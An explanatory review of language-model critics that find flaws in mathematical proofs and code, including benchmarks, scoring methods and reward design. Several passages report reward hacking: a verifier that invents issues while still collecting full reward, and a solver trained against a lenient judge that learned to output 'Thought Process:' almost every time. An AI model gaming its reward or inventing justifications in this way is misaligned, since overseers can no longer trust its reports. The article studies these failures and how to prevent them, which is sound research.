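# Automated critics that list flaws in model reasoning and suggest improvements

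## What an automated critic reads and writes

An automated critic is a language model that reads a written solution to a problem and lists specific flaws in it, often with a suggestion for fixing each one. The solution usually comes from another language model, though a model can criticise its own work. Researchers have built critics for school arithmetic, competition proofs, computer code and summaries of short texts. Most of these researchers hope that written criticism can help a model improve its work, roughly as a referee's report helps a scientist revise a paper, but how often it does so is an open question.

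In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries. They also distinguished four tasks that are easy to confuse: deciding whether an answer has a flaw, describing the flaw, checking whether the description is right, and writing a better answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (late 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues used a critic to train a model that writes olympiad-level proofs.

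The model that produces the reasoning is called the solver, or in some papers the actor, generator or executor. The critic is also called a reviewer or verifier, and the text it writes is called a critique.

### The loop of solution, critique and revision

The solver reads a problem and writes a solution, meaning its reasoning steps and a final answer. The critic reads the problem and the solution and writes a critique. The solver then reads all of this and writes a new answer, the revision. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, put the loop in three lines:

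- solution: y = π_θ(x)
- critique: c = π_φ(x, y)
- revision: y′ = π_θ(x, y, c)

Here x is the problem, π_θ the solver and π_φ the critic. The loop can run for several rounds, with earlier solutions and critiques added to each model's input. If one model is both solver and critic, the critique is a self-critique. Removing c from the last line gives direct revision, in which the solver rereads its earlier answer and tries to improve it without a critique. Direct revision matters as a control because a solver sometimes fixes its mistake unaided on a second attempt.

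In Xi and colleagues' worked example, the problem is to find how many positive integers x satisfy x² + 4x + 4 < 20. The solver rewrites this as (x + 2)² < 16, when it should have kept the 20, and answers 5. The critic marks step 1 correct and step 2 wrong, explains the error, and adds that the correct count is 2. The revised solution then gives 2, but the critique had already stated that answer, so the revision is weak evidence that the explanation helped. The diagnosis is also incomplete. With 16 on the right-hand side, only x = 1 satisfies the inequality, so the solver must have made another error after step 2 to get 5.

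*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) publishes the full instructions for its critic, which end with slots for the problem and the solution. The critic gets no answer key and cannot see the computation inside the solver. Sometimes a critic works from less than the full reasoning. In *Double-Checker* (2025), a method for models that first think at length and then write a summary, the critique analyses the summary. A critic can therefore judge whether the written argument holds up, but it cannot tell why the solver wrote a bad step or whether the solver reached its answer by the steps it wrote down.

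### Four responses to one wrong solution

Take a small problem: how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 3? A solver writes:

1. 50 of them are divisible by 2.
2. 33 are divisible by 3.
3. So 83 are divisible by either.
4. So 17 are divisible by neither.

The right answer is 33. Step 3 counts the 16 multiples of 6 twice, once among the 50 and once among the 33. The correct total for "either" is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67, which leaves 33.

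An automated reader could respond to this solution in at least four ways:

- a score: 0.1 out of 1
- a verdict: the solution is wrong
- an issue: step 3 adds 50 and 33, but the multiples of 6 are in both counts, so the sum includes them twice
- a suggestion: subtract 16 from the sum in step 3, then redo step 4

A reward model outputs only a number for how good an answer is, usually so that training can push the number up. A score of 0.1 is fair for this solution, but it would be just as fair for one that went wrong somewhere else. Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023), in *REFINER*, built an early critic because they saw no clear way to define a single number that captures different kinds of reasoning error.

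Step-scoring models, which most papers call process reward models, come closer to identifying flaws. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard kind, which takes the problem and the steps so far and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for the latest step. For the count above, it might output 0.97, 0.95, 0.06 and 0.05. These scores place the error at step 3, but the reader still has to work out what it is.

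An answer checker ignores the reasoning. It extracts the final answer, here 17, compares it with a reference answer, here 33, and returns a verdict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys how such checkers fail. Rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject between 7 and 14 per cent of right ones, often because the format differs, as with "1/2" and "0.5". Newer checkers use a language model to compare the answers and are, confusingly, also called verifiers. They still need a reference answer. The verifier in *AutoVerifier* (2026), for example, takes the question, the reference answer and the candidate response as its input. A critic works without a reference answer, which makes it interesting for problems that nobody has solved yet.

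Answer checkers also miss invalid reasoning that reaches the right answer, however well they handle formats. If the solver had written "33 numbers are divisible by 3, so 33 are divisible by neither", it would pass because the final number is correct, even though the reasoning is nonsense. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether this counts as a checker error depends on whether the designer meant to reward right answers or valid reasoning. Designers don't have that choice for proofs that have no final answer to compare, so something has to read the argument.

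The boundary between critics and scorers is blurry. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains models with three output formats: a single yes or no on the final answer, a verdict for every step, and a written rationale before each step's verdict. The third format contains most of what a critique contains. Shao and colleagues' verifier likewise describes the issues it finds in a proof, then gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Such systems serve as critics when a solver or a person reads the rationale, and as reward models when only the score is kept.

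### The parts of an issue

An issue is one claimed flaw. A complete issue includes a location, a claim about what is wrong, a reason to believe the claim, a severity and a suggested change. The table shows a critique of the count above, with one true issue and one false one.

| Part | True issue | False issue |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Step 3, "83 are divisible by either" | Step 2, "33 are divisible by 3" |
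| Claim | The total is too high | The count should be 34 |
| Reason | The 16 multiples of 6 are in both counts | 100 ÷ 3 is 33.3, which rounds up to 34 |
| Severity | Critical error | Critical error |
| Suggested change | Subtract 16 from the sum | Replace 33 with 34 |

The issues in both columns have the same form and sound equally confident, so a reader can only tell them apart by checking the reasons given. The true issue can be confirmed by noticing that 6 is a multiple of both 2 and 3. The false one can be refuted by working out that the 34th multiple of 3 is 102. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) includes this kind of evidence in its definition of a critique, which is a claim plus a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that lets a verifier check the claim within a fixed amount of effort.

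Real critics often leave out parts of a critique. Feedback in *REFINER* consists of an error type with an optional position and an optional hint. For example, it may say that the operator in a certain equation is incorrect, which gives a location and a claim but no reason. Huang and Yang require more from their critic, which must quote the phrase where each issue occurs, describe the problem, and classify it as either a critical error, which breaks the logic of the proof, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be true but the argument is incomplete. Their example of a critical error is subtracting one inequality from another, while swapping a limit and an integral without proving that the swap is valid is a justification gap.

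The severity of a flaw also determines what the critic reads next. After a gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and keeps checking. After a critical error, it skips every step that depends on the error. It would therefore skip step 4 of the count, and a second mistake there would go unreported until the next round.

Huang and Yang also forbid their critic to correct anything it finds. The solver gets a list of issues with no suggestions and has to work out the repairs itself. *Double-Checker* instead requires "actionable improvement suggestions" alongside the analysis and the verdict. A critique can identify a flaw clearly without explaining how to fix it, or give a clear instruction, such as "replace 33 with 34", without explaining what is wrong.

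### Three uses, and three kinds of evidence

People use critiques to revise the current answer, to train the solver to give better answers later, and to help someone judge whether an answer is right.

Unlike revision, the loop described above, training changes the solver's weights, generally by one of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the output they want and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce them. Critics can be trained this way too. Xi, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on 76,321 solutions paired with critiques. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of copying examples, a procedure gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that receive higher rewards more frequent. The reward may come from an answer checker or from a critic's score.

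The third use is in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to evaluate or that the systems do better than their supervisors. Saunders and colleagues proposed critiques as a partial solution, assuming that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

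A critique that works for one of these uses can fail for another. Suppose a critic reports only the false issue, "step 2 should be 34", and concludes that the solution is wrong. For training with a reward that depends on the verdict, this critique is as good as a perfect one, because the solution is wrong. Shao and colleagues found that their own verifier could collect full reward for a correct score while inventing the issues behind it, so they added meta-verification, a second check on whether the reported issues exist. For revision, the same critique is useless. A solver that follows it gets 84 in step 3 and 16 at the end, which is a miscorrection, since it replaces one wrong answer with another. If the original solution had been right, the same advice would have turned 33 into 32. A person judging the answer loses a few seconds to the false issue on a problem this size, or an afternoon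 on a long proof.

A good revision also doesn't show that the critique was good, because a solver sometimes ignores poor feedback and reaches the right answer from its own knowledge. Partly for this reason, Xi, Yang and colleagues filtered their training data by running the solver ten times on each critique and keeping the critique only if more than 30 per cent of the revisions were right.

Training carries a risk that a single revision does not, because the solver adapts to whatever earns reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that gave too much credit to phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning. After a solver was trained against this judge, 94 per cent of the solver's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". A test of the judge on ordinary answers could easily have missed the problem.

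*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained critics with a reward based on whether the solver's revision was right, and tried three versions of that reward. With each version, the critic got better at recognising either correct or incorrect solutions, but worse at recognising the other kind. The critics became either too timid, encouraging the solver to keep wrong answers, or too aggressive, risking changes to right ones. These experiments used a small model on school-level problems, so the size of the effect may differ for stronger critics.

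OpenAI's studies of 2022 and 2024 found that model critiques helped people catch flaws in summaries and code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critics can also report problems that do not exist. The OpenAI results concern human readers and do not show whether a solver would learn anything from the same critiques.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) comes closest to testing whether a critic's success in one use carries over to another within a single system. Its model writes a critique after each step of its own reasoning. When the model was trained with a reward for accurate critiques, its detection of wrong steps rose from 31.6 to 57.3 per cent, according to labels from another language model. Despite this improvement, using the step critiques to reward the reasoning itself produced no robust gains. The paper reports only one formulation of that reward, and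 a better one might work.

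## How a critic finds and locates an error

A critic can correctly judge that a solution is wrong without finding the mistake. In the running example, a solver counts the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 3, and answers 17. Half of all integers are odd, and about two-thirds of those are not multiples of 3, so the answer should be about 33. A critic that makes this estimate can reject 17 without reading the solver's steps, but the solver would not learn where the mistake is.

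### Four abilities

A critic detects that something is wrong, locates the first wrong step, explains why it is wrong, and grades how much it matters. In the counting example, the first wrong step is step 3, because 50 + 33 counts the multiples of 6 twice. This error is serious because the final answer depends on it. If step 2 had also said that the largest multiple of 3 below 100 is 96, that would be an error too (it is 99), but a harmless one, since no later step uses it.

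A critic can succeed at one of these and fail at the next. The false issue described earlier, that step 2 should say 34, has the correct verdict but the wrong location. A critic that faulted step 3 for bad addition would have the right location but the wrong reason, since 50 + 33 is 83. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) therefore treats pointing to the wrong step as a separate mistake, called inaccurate step identification.

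Step 4 of the count correctly subtracts 83 from 100 to get 17, but the 83 is wrong because of an error in step 3. If a critic reports step 4 as a second error, the solver may redo the subtraction and get 17 again.

Tests for critics treat such a step differently. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, told their annotators to stop at the first wrong step, so step 4 would get no label. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, count every step that derives from an earlier mistake as wrong, in line with the strict marking of proof competitions. A critic that called step 4 a valid subtraction would lose marks on *Hard2Verify*, though the remark is true and might help the solver.

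### Locating the first error

In 2023, language models often failed to locate errors even in simple puzzles. Tyen and colleagues collected 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 model wrote for five kinds of task, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. Annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was, so the mistakes were not subtle. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly identified the step containing the first mistake, or reported that there was none, 52.9 per cent of the time.

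In the second half of the experiment, PaLM 2 received the location of the error instead of searching for it. The model replaced the marked step with a different one and continued from there. This corrected 18 to 44 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a randomly chosen step corrected only 5 to 22 per cent, so the gain was not just from trying again. Up to 11 per cent of the answers that had been right became wrong, though these figures are based on a few dozen solutions per task.

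Tyen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was finding mistakes, not correcting them. This is a fair reading, but the solver received labels instead of a critique. The labels always gave the right place to restart, and they also identified the solutions without mistakes, which the solver left unchanged. When the researchers simulated less accurate labels, the gains outweighed the losses in most tasks once roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the locations were right. No critic they tested was that accurate overall.

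Newer critics do much better on much harder material. For *Hard2Verify*, mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, mostly to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The main score is balanced F1, 2ab/(a + b), where a is the percentage of sound solutions a critic accepts and b is the percentage of flawed ones it catches. A critic that accepts every solution scores 0 because b is 0.

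GPT-5 scored 89.5 for judging whole solutions but 69.7 for naming the first wrong step. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5 and 52.5. Part of each gap comes from the prompts, because the first score uses a verdict on every step, while the second comes from asking directly for a step number. When Pandit and colleagues instead used the step verdicts to find the first error, GPT-5 rose to 75.7 and Gemini to 62.8. Both scores then came from the same outputs, but gaps of about 14 and 23 points remained.

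Asking for a verdict on every step did not help every critic. It lowered the location score of Seed-OSS-36B, a smaller model from ByteDance, from 45.2 to 33.6. The weaker critics in the test failed mainly because they accepted nearly every step. In one case, Seed-OSS-36B accepted a general claim that the solver had proved for only one input.

The claim that language models cannot find reasoning errors is now too strong, although scores on olympiad proofs and word-sorting puzzles can't be compared directly. Difficulty still matters a great deal. One step-scoring model gets 78.3 on an older, easier benchmark but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate errors in students' solutions even when the prompt includes a reference solution.

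Many critics are asked only for the first error. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) instructs the critic to read from the beginning, stop at the first bad step, quote it and explain it. This keeps errors inherited from the first one out of the critique. However, an independent error later in the solution goes unreported until another round, and if the first error is trivial, the critic may never reach the one that matters.

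### The olympiad pipeline

Huang and Yang ask for a full list of issues instead. Their pipeline relies on self-critique, with different instructions for the model in each role. It runs as follows:

1. The model writes a solution. The instructions put rigour above reaching an answer, and ask for proven partial results if the model cannot finish.
2. The model reviews and improves its own solution before any critic reads it. Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend at most 32,768 tokens (word fragments) on thinking per request and almost always used them up in the first step, so this step gives it room to continue.
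3. The critic writes a bug report, which lists critical errors and justification gaps and then goes through the solution step by step. Although it skips whatever depends on a critical error, it must still check independent parts, such as the other cases in a proof by cases.
4. An optional review goes through the bug report and deletes issues that are not real.
5. The solver revises the solution using the report, and the new version goes back to step 3. If the solver disagrees with an issue, it should rewrite the passage to prevent the misunderstanding, much as an author would respond to a mistaken referee.
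6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the critic five times. It rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

After a good first report on the count, the solver would change 83 to 67, and the next pass would check the new subtraction. If the report had also included a claim that step 2 should say 34, the review in step 4 of the pipeline should remove that claim.

Huang and Yang tried the pipeline on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. It solved five of the six with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Huang and Yang report this as about 85.7 per cent, although five out of six is 83.3. For comparison, the evaluation project MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose its best one. The chosen solutions scored 31.6 per cent for Gemini, 21.4 for Grok-4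 and 38.1 for GPT-5.

MathArena also ran the pipeline on a 2025 competition for university students, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pipeline scored 94.5 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent for the model alone, and would have placed third among 434 human participants. This is the stronger of the two results because an outside group produced it, on problems that appeared after Huang and Yang released their code.

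The critic's share of the gain is less clear. The pipeline also gives the solver a second attempt without a critique, and Huang and Yang repeat the whole procedure several times to get a correct solution. They report no version with the critic removed. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, a separate team at Tsinghua University (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) built a similar loop around the newer Gemini 3 Pro and graded its proofs for the same six problems by hand. The model scored 13 out of 42 without the loop, 17 with a critic that read each whole proof up to twelve times, and 22 with a critic that also examined smaller and smaller parts of it. Only the checking method changed between the last two scores, but four of the five extra points came from a single problem.

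Huang and Yang also have no measurements of the critic itself, but their impression from long use is that it seldom misses a critical error and sometimes reports gaps that no mathematician would worry about. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested the critic's prompt on a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, taking the majority of five verdicts. With a general-purpose prompt, only 18 per cent of the proofs the model accepted were sound. With Huang and Yang's prompt, 58 per cent were sound, and the model still accepted 87 per cent of all sound proofs.

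Sound proofs were scarce in this test, so even a modest rate of missed errors leaves many flawed proofs among the accepted ones, and the 58 per cent does not necessarily mean that the critic misses a lot. The same is true wherever solvers rarely succeed, which is where people most want a critic.

### Matching a critic's issues to an expert's

A list of issues is harder to score than a verdict, because two people can describe the same flaw in different words or disagree about which flaw matters. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) address this in *AdvancedMathBench* by comparing each critique with detailed expert notes. Their test for critics contains 888 model-written proofs in undergraduate and doctoral mathematics. For each proof, the experts recorded the step of the first fatal error, which invalidates the whole argument, and the steps of any earlier recoverable errors, which need only a local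 correction. They also wrote a comment explaining what was wrong.

The experts continued past the first flaw because model-written proofs often contain a minor slip before the serious error. One proof tries to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter among curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is recoverable. The fatal error is at step 9, where the argument has shown that any shortest curve must be a circle but never establishes that a shortest curve exists. A test that recorded only the first error would have given step 5 as the answer.

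A second model, gpt-oss-120b, then compares the critic's issues with the experts' notes. An issue counts as a match only if it points to the same step, gives materially the same reason, and has support in the text of the proof. For a proof with a fatal error, the critique receives one of four grades:

| Grade | Credit | What the critique does |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | Finds the first fatal error and every recoverable error before it, with no material false issue |
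| Basic match | 0.75 | Finds the first fatal error, but misses some recoverable ones or adds a few minor false issues |
| Poor match | 0.5 | Rejects the proof but misses the first fatal error, or obscures it with false issues |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | Accepts the proof |

The experts did not have to label anything after the first fatal error, so a critic gets no credit for raising issues in that part of the proof and is penalized only if the text of the proof does not support them. In the counting example, step 3 would be the fatal error. A critique that reported step 3 and added that step 4 gives the wrong total could still be an exact match, but one that reported only step 4 would be a poor match.

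On a sample that experts also graded, gpt-oss-120b's grades matched theirs 96.7 per cent of the time. The table gives the results for all eleven critics. The third column counts only verdicts, while the last two also take location and reasons into account.

| Critic | Sound proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Score on flawed proofs, with location and reasons | Balanced F1, with location and reasons |
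|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 78.4 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 63.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 50.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5 | 55.2 | 43.0 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
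| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 47.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 30.7 | 46.4 |

On average, scores on flawed proofs fall by 12.3 points when grading includes the location of the error and the critic's reasons. These lower scores are still generous, because a critic that rejects a flawed proof for an invented reason gets half credit. However, the scoring is harsh when a proof has only recoverable flaws. The proof still counts as flawed, so a critic that finds nothing worth reporting gets zero.

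The critics also fail in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected few flawed proofs, but its score fell by only about 3 points when reasons counted, which suggests that its objections usually matched the experts' when it raised any. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected nearly twice as many, and its score fell by 18 points. Across its runs it also rejected 95 sound proofs. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or unusual notation as a real error.

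Models that were better at writing proofs were stricter critics, but not clearly better ones overall. On 31 doctoral problems that the eleven models both solved and checked, proof-writing had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the score on flawed proofs, −0.49 with acceptance of sound proofs, and only 0.21 with balanced F1. Eleven models are a small sample for such a claim.

In *Hard2Verify*, models judged a larger share of the steps in their own solutions correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, but the result shows only that the models did better than a critic that accepts every step. Such a critic would agree with the experts on exactly the share of steps that the solver got right.

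### Errors of omission

Proof benchmarks rely on experts to find the errors, and experts miss some. If testers plant the errors instead, they know where they are. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) inserted ten errors into each of 10 published psychology papers, then ran the papers through versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and through two commercial reviewing tools. Some errors were altered statements and others were deletions. Litvak began removing text because his first set of errors, which were more basic, was too easy.

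The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one of these, Litvak had removed a paper's statements that the study was pre-registered and that it reported all its measures and exclusions. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the original researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

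A critic that checks a text line by line can miss an omission because there is no line to object to. The same weakness appears in mathematics. About 22 per cent of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted in *AdvancedMathBench* had structural errors, a category that includes incomplete arguments. In *Hard2Verify*, Seed-OSS-36B accepted a proof by cases that left out a case. Huang and Yang require a quotation for every issue, which makes issues easy to check but may not help much with omissions, because the critic can quote only the text around the gap.

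Litvak did not measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 planted errors. Because the papers also had flaws of their own, nobody knows how many of the other comments were justified, and issue precision is therefore unknown. The systems that caught the most errors generally made the most comments. Another language model matched the comments to the planted errors, with only some of its decisions checked by hand, so the 71 is an estimate of issue recall for those errors.

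### What repeated passes do

If one reading misses an error, another may catch it, and this is why Huang and Yang require five clean passes before accepting a solution. Suppose that a single pass misses a certain flaw with probability m and rejects a sound answer with probability f, and that the passes are independent. Then with n passes:

- the chance that all of them miss the flaw is mⁿ
- the chance that at least one rejects a sound answer is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

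For m = 0.3 and f = 0.1, this gives:

| Passes | Flaw missed by all | Sound answer rejected at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 41% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 57% |

With five passes, the critic very rarely misses a flaw, but it rejects two in five sound answers at least once. This may be tolerable in a revision loop, where the solver gets another chance after a rejection, but not when the critic's verdict is final. Similarly, Tyen and colleagues found that critics wrongly objected to more error-free solutions when they judged each step in a separate request, and suggested that every extra request is another opportunity to report a mistake.

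Majority voting keeps false rejections from accumulating as passes are added, but it misses difficult errors that only a minority of passes catch. If each pass has a 30 per cent chance of catching a flaw, a majority of five independent passes catches it only 16 per cent of the time. Rejecting on any objection catches it 83 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting hardly changed their results, while rejecting on any objection improved them steadily as they added passes.

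The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the passes are independent. Repeated passes use the same model and prompt on the same text, so a flaw the model misses once is likely to be missed again. Suppose a critic misses half of all flaws with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.5. A single pass still misses 30 per cent on average, but five passes together miss 1.6 per cent, more than six times the figure in the table. If the critic always catches the same 70 per cent of flaws and never catches the rest, five passes miss 30 per cent, the same as one pass.

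Kong and colleagues' results on real data show that a critic's errors can be correlated across repeated passes. The critic they trained for their benchmark missed 23 per cent of flawed proofs in a single pass. If its errors were independent, requiring a proof to pass eight times would have cut that to fewer than one in 100,000, but the critic still missed 15 per cent. The correlation also helped the solver, because false rejections rose only from 18.6 to 20.6 per cent, compared with about 81 per cent if they had been independent. The sample was only 94 proofs, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

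Mahdavi and colleagues found that GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 flawed proofs written by a weaker model. Taking the majority of five verdicts did not fix the problem, and neither did adding a reference solution to the prompt. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers and found no additional errors, but pooling the different models' findings raised the total from 71 errors to 91. Different models share fewer blind spots than repeated runs of one model do, although the seven omissions show that they share some.

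Instead of repeating its check, a critic can reason for longer in a single pass. In *Hard2Verify*, raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to high increased its balanced F1 for judging steps from 59.7 to 70.9, while majority votes over up to 16 low-effort passes made almost no difference.

A critic can also read a different part of the proof on each pass. The best-scoring critic in Huang and colleagues' olympiad test checked the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stopped as soon as it found an error. On 1,000 olympiad proofs graded by people, a version with at most seven checks per proof raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 from 76.8 to 83.3, but the share of sound proofs it accepted fell from 91.7 to 85.0 per cent.

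Some of that drop may not be a real loss. Huang and colleagues examined samples of proofs that graders had marked correct but a critic had rejected. Of 20 rejections by GPT-5, nine identified critical errors that the graders had missed, nine identified minor flaws, and two were baseless. Of 20 rejections by the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were baseless.

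## How false issues are detected and discouraged

A critic that objects to every step will never miss an error, but its reader then has to work out which objections are real. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 critic for computer code, had a milder form of this trade-off, because at settings where it caught more bugs, it also reported more that didn't exist. Researchers try to remove false issues by checking the critic's objections, or to train the critic to raise fewer of them.

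### Issue precision and issue recall

Issue precision is the share of reported issues that are real, and issue recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports. With TP for the number of real flaws it reports, FP for false issues and FN for real flaws it misses:

- issue precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- issue recall = TP / (TP + FN)

In the running example, the solver counts the multiples of 6 twice in step 3 and gets 17 instead of 33. Suppose a critic reports this error but also reports, incorrectly, that the 33 in step 2 should be 34. One of its two reported flaws is real, so its precision is 1/2, and it found the only real flaw, so its recall is 1. If it had reported only the false flaw in step 2, its precision and recall would both be 0, even though it would have correctly judged the solution to be wrong.

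These numbers depend on what the tester counts as a flaw. A tester who also marks step 4 as wrong, because it uses the bad total from step 3, would put the same critic's recall at 1/2. A critic that reports nothing has undefined precision (0/0), so the tester has to decide how to score it.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) measured both quantities on research mathematics. The proofs came from First Proof, a project that gives AI systems problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. Four systems wrote 39 solutions to the project's second set of ten problems, and at least two expert referees read each solution (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and 3 sound, and condensed the referees' reports into a list of 24 errors. GPT-5.5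 then read each proof and listed its objections. An objection counted as real only if a referee had described the same error.

GPT-5.5 had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.54, so about one in four of its objections matched nothing in the referees' reports, and it missed nearly half of the errors the referees had found. The true precision may be a little higher, because the referees may have missed some real errors, as the graders did in Huang and colleagues' olympiad test.

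Barkallah and colleagues improved on this by rewriting each proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model checks every module separately, then, in a final request called the calibrator, reviews the resulting objections and selects those serious enough to report. Recall rose to 0.66, meaning the method found roughly three more of the 24 errors, while precision hardly changed, from 0.76 to 0.77. On the olympiad solutions of *Hard2Verify*, using a smaller model and eight runs per proof, the method flagged 28 per cent fewer sound steps than direct reading. The balance between precision and recall got worse when the researchers removed the calibrator, so the second review of the objections contributed to the results.

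Another way to estimate precision is to give critics texts without planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does this with astrophysics and machine learning papers, using 15 clean copies and 45 copies with planted errors in each field. A clean copy can still have real flaws, so the audit includes a separate judgement of which complaints are false.

### Right verdicts with invented flaws

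A critic's verdict is a poor test of its reasons because it can take only a few values. If a proof is wrong, a list of invented issues supports the same verdict as a list of real ones. A critic could learn to reject all long proofs of hard problems, since these are usually wrong, and attach a plausible complaint to each.

The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 had this opportunity. To train it, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write and repeatedly refine proofs, and asked experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a proof with sound logic but minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scored 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of the issues, and predicts the score. At first, its reward in reinforcement learning was:

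reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|)

The format term is 1 if the response contains the required phrases and a score, and 0 otherwise. The formula does not depend on the issues the verifier lists. If a proof's correct score is 0.5 because it omits a detail in one lemma, a verifier that predicts 0.5 but reports a flaw in a different, sound lemma still receives 1 × (1 − 0) = 1.

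Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with meta-verification. Experts rated the quality of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used these ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and rates the analysis as follows:

- 0 if all the reported issues are false
- 0.5 if some are real and some are false
- 1 if all are real or there are none, provided that the analysis describes the proof accurately and its score fits the issues

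The verifier's reward is then multiplied by this rating. For a proof that the experts scored 0.5, the formula and the rating rules give:

| Verifier's response | Reward before | Meta-verifier's rating | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 0.5 and reports the real flaw | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicts 0.5 and invents a flaw | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicts 0.5 and reports one real and one invented flaw | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
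| Predicts 1 and reports nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The new reward also changes the verifier's best choice when it is unsure whether a flaw is real. Suppose it has good reason to think a proof is worth 0.5, but the only flaw it can find has probability q of being real. Reporting that flaw gives an expected reward of q, while reporting nothing and predicting 1 gives 0.5. Reporting is now better only if q is above 0.5, whereas under the old reward it always gave 1. If the proof is fatally flawed, however, reporting nothing gives 0, so reporting even a doubtful flaw is better. The new reward therefore discourages doubtful reports most strongly on proofs that are sound or nearly so.

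With meta-verification in the reward, the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's score predictions stayed equally accurate. Some of the rise could come from analyses that suit the meta-verifier in particular, since training had pushed the verifier towards whatever it rates highly. An analysis that lists no issues can get full marks, so a rating of 0.96 doesn't mean that 96 per cent of the reported issues were real.

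The rating rules explicitly require the meta-verifier to treat an analysis that finds no errors as reasonable, even when the proof has obvious ones. Meta-verification here checks precision, and the verifier is penalized for missed errors only when they lead to a wrong score. If a proof has two fatal errors, reporting one earns the same reward as reporting both. In *ScalePRM*, the second checker is also instructed to look for errors the first verifier missed. This requires searching the solution again, which loses much of the saving from checking a short list.

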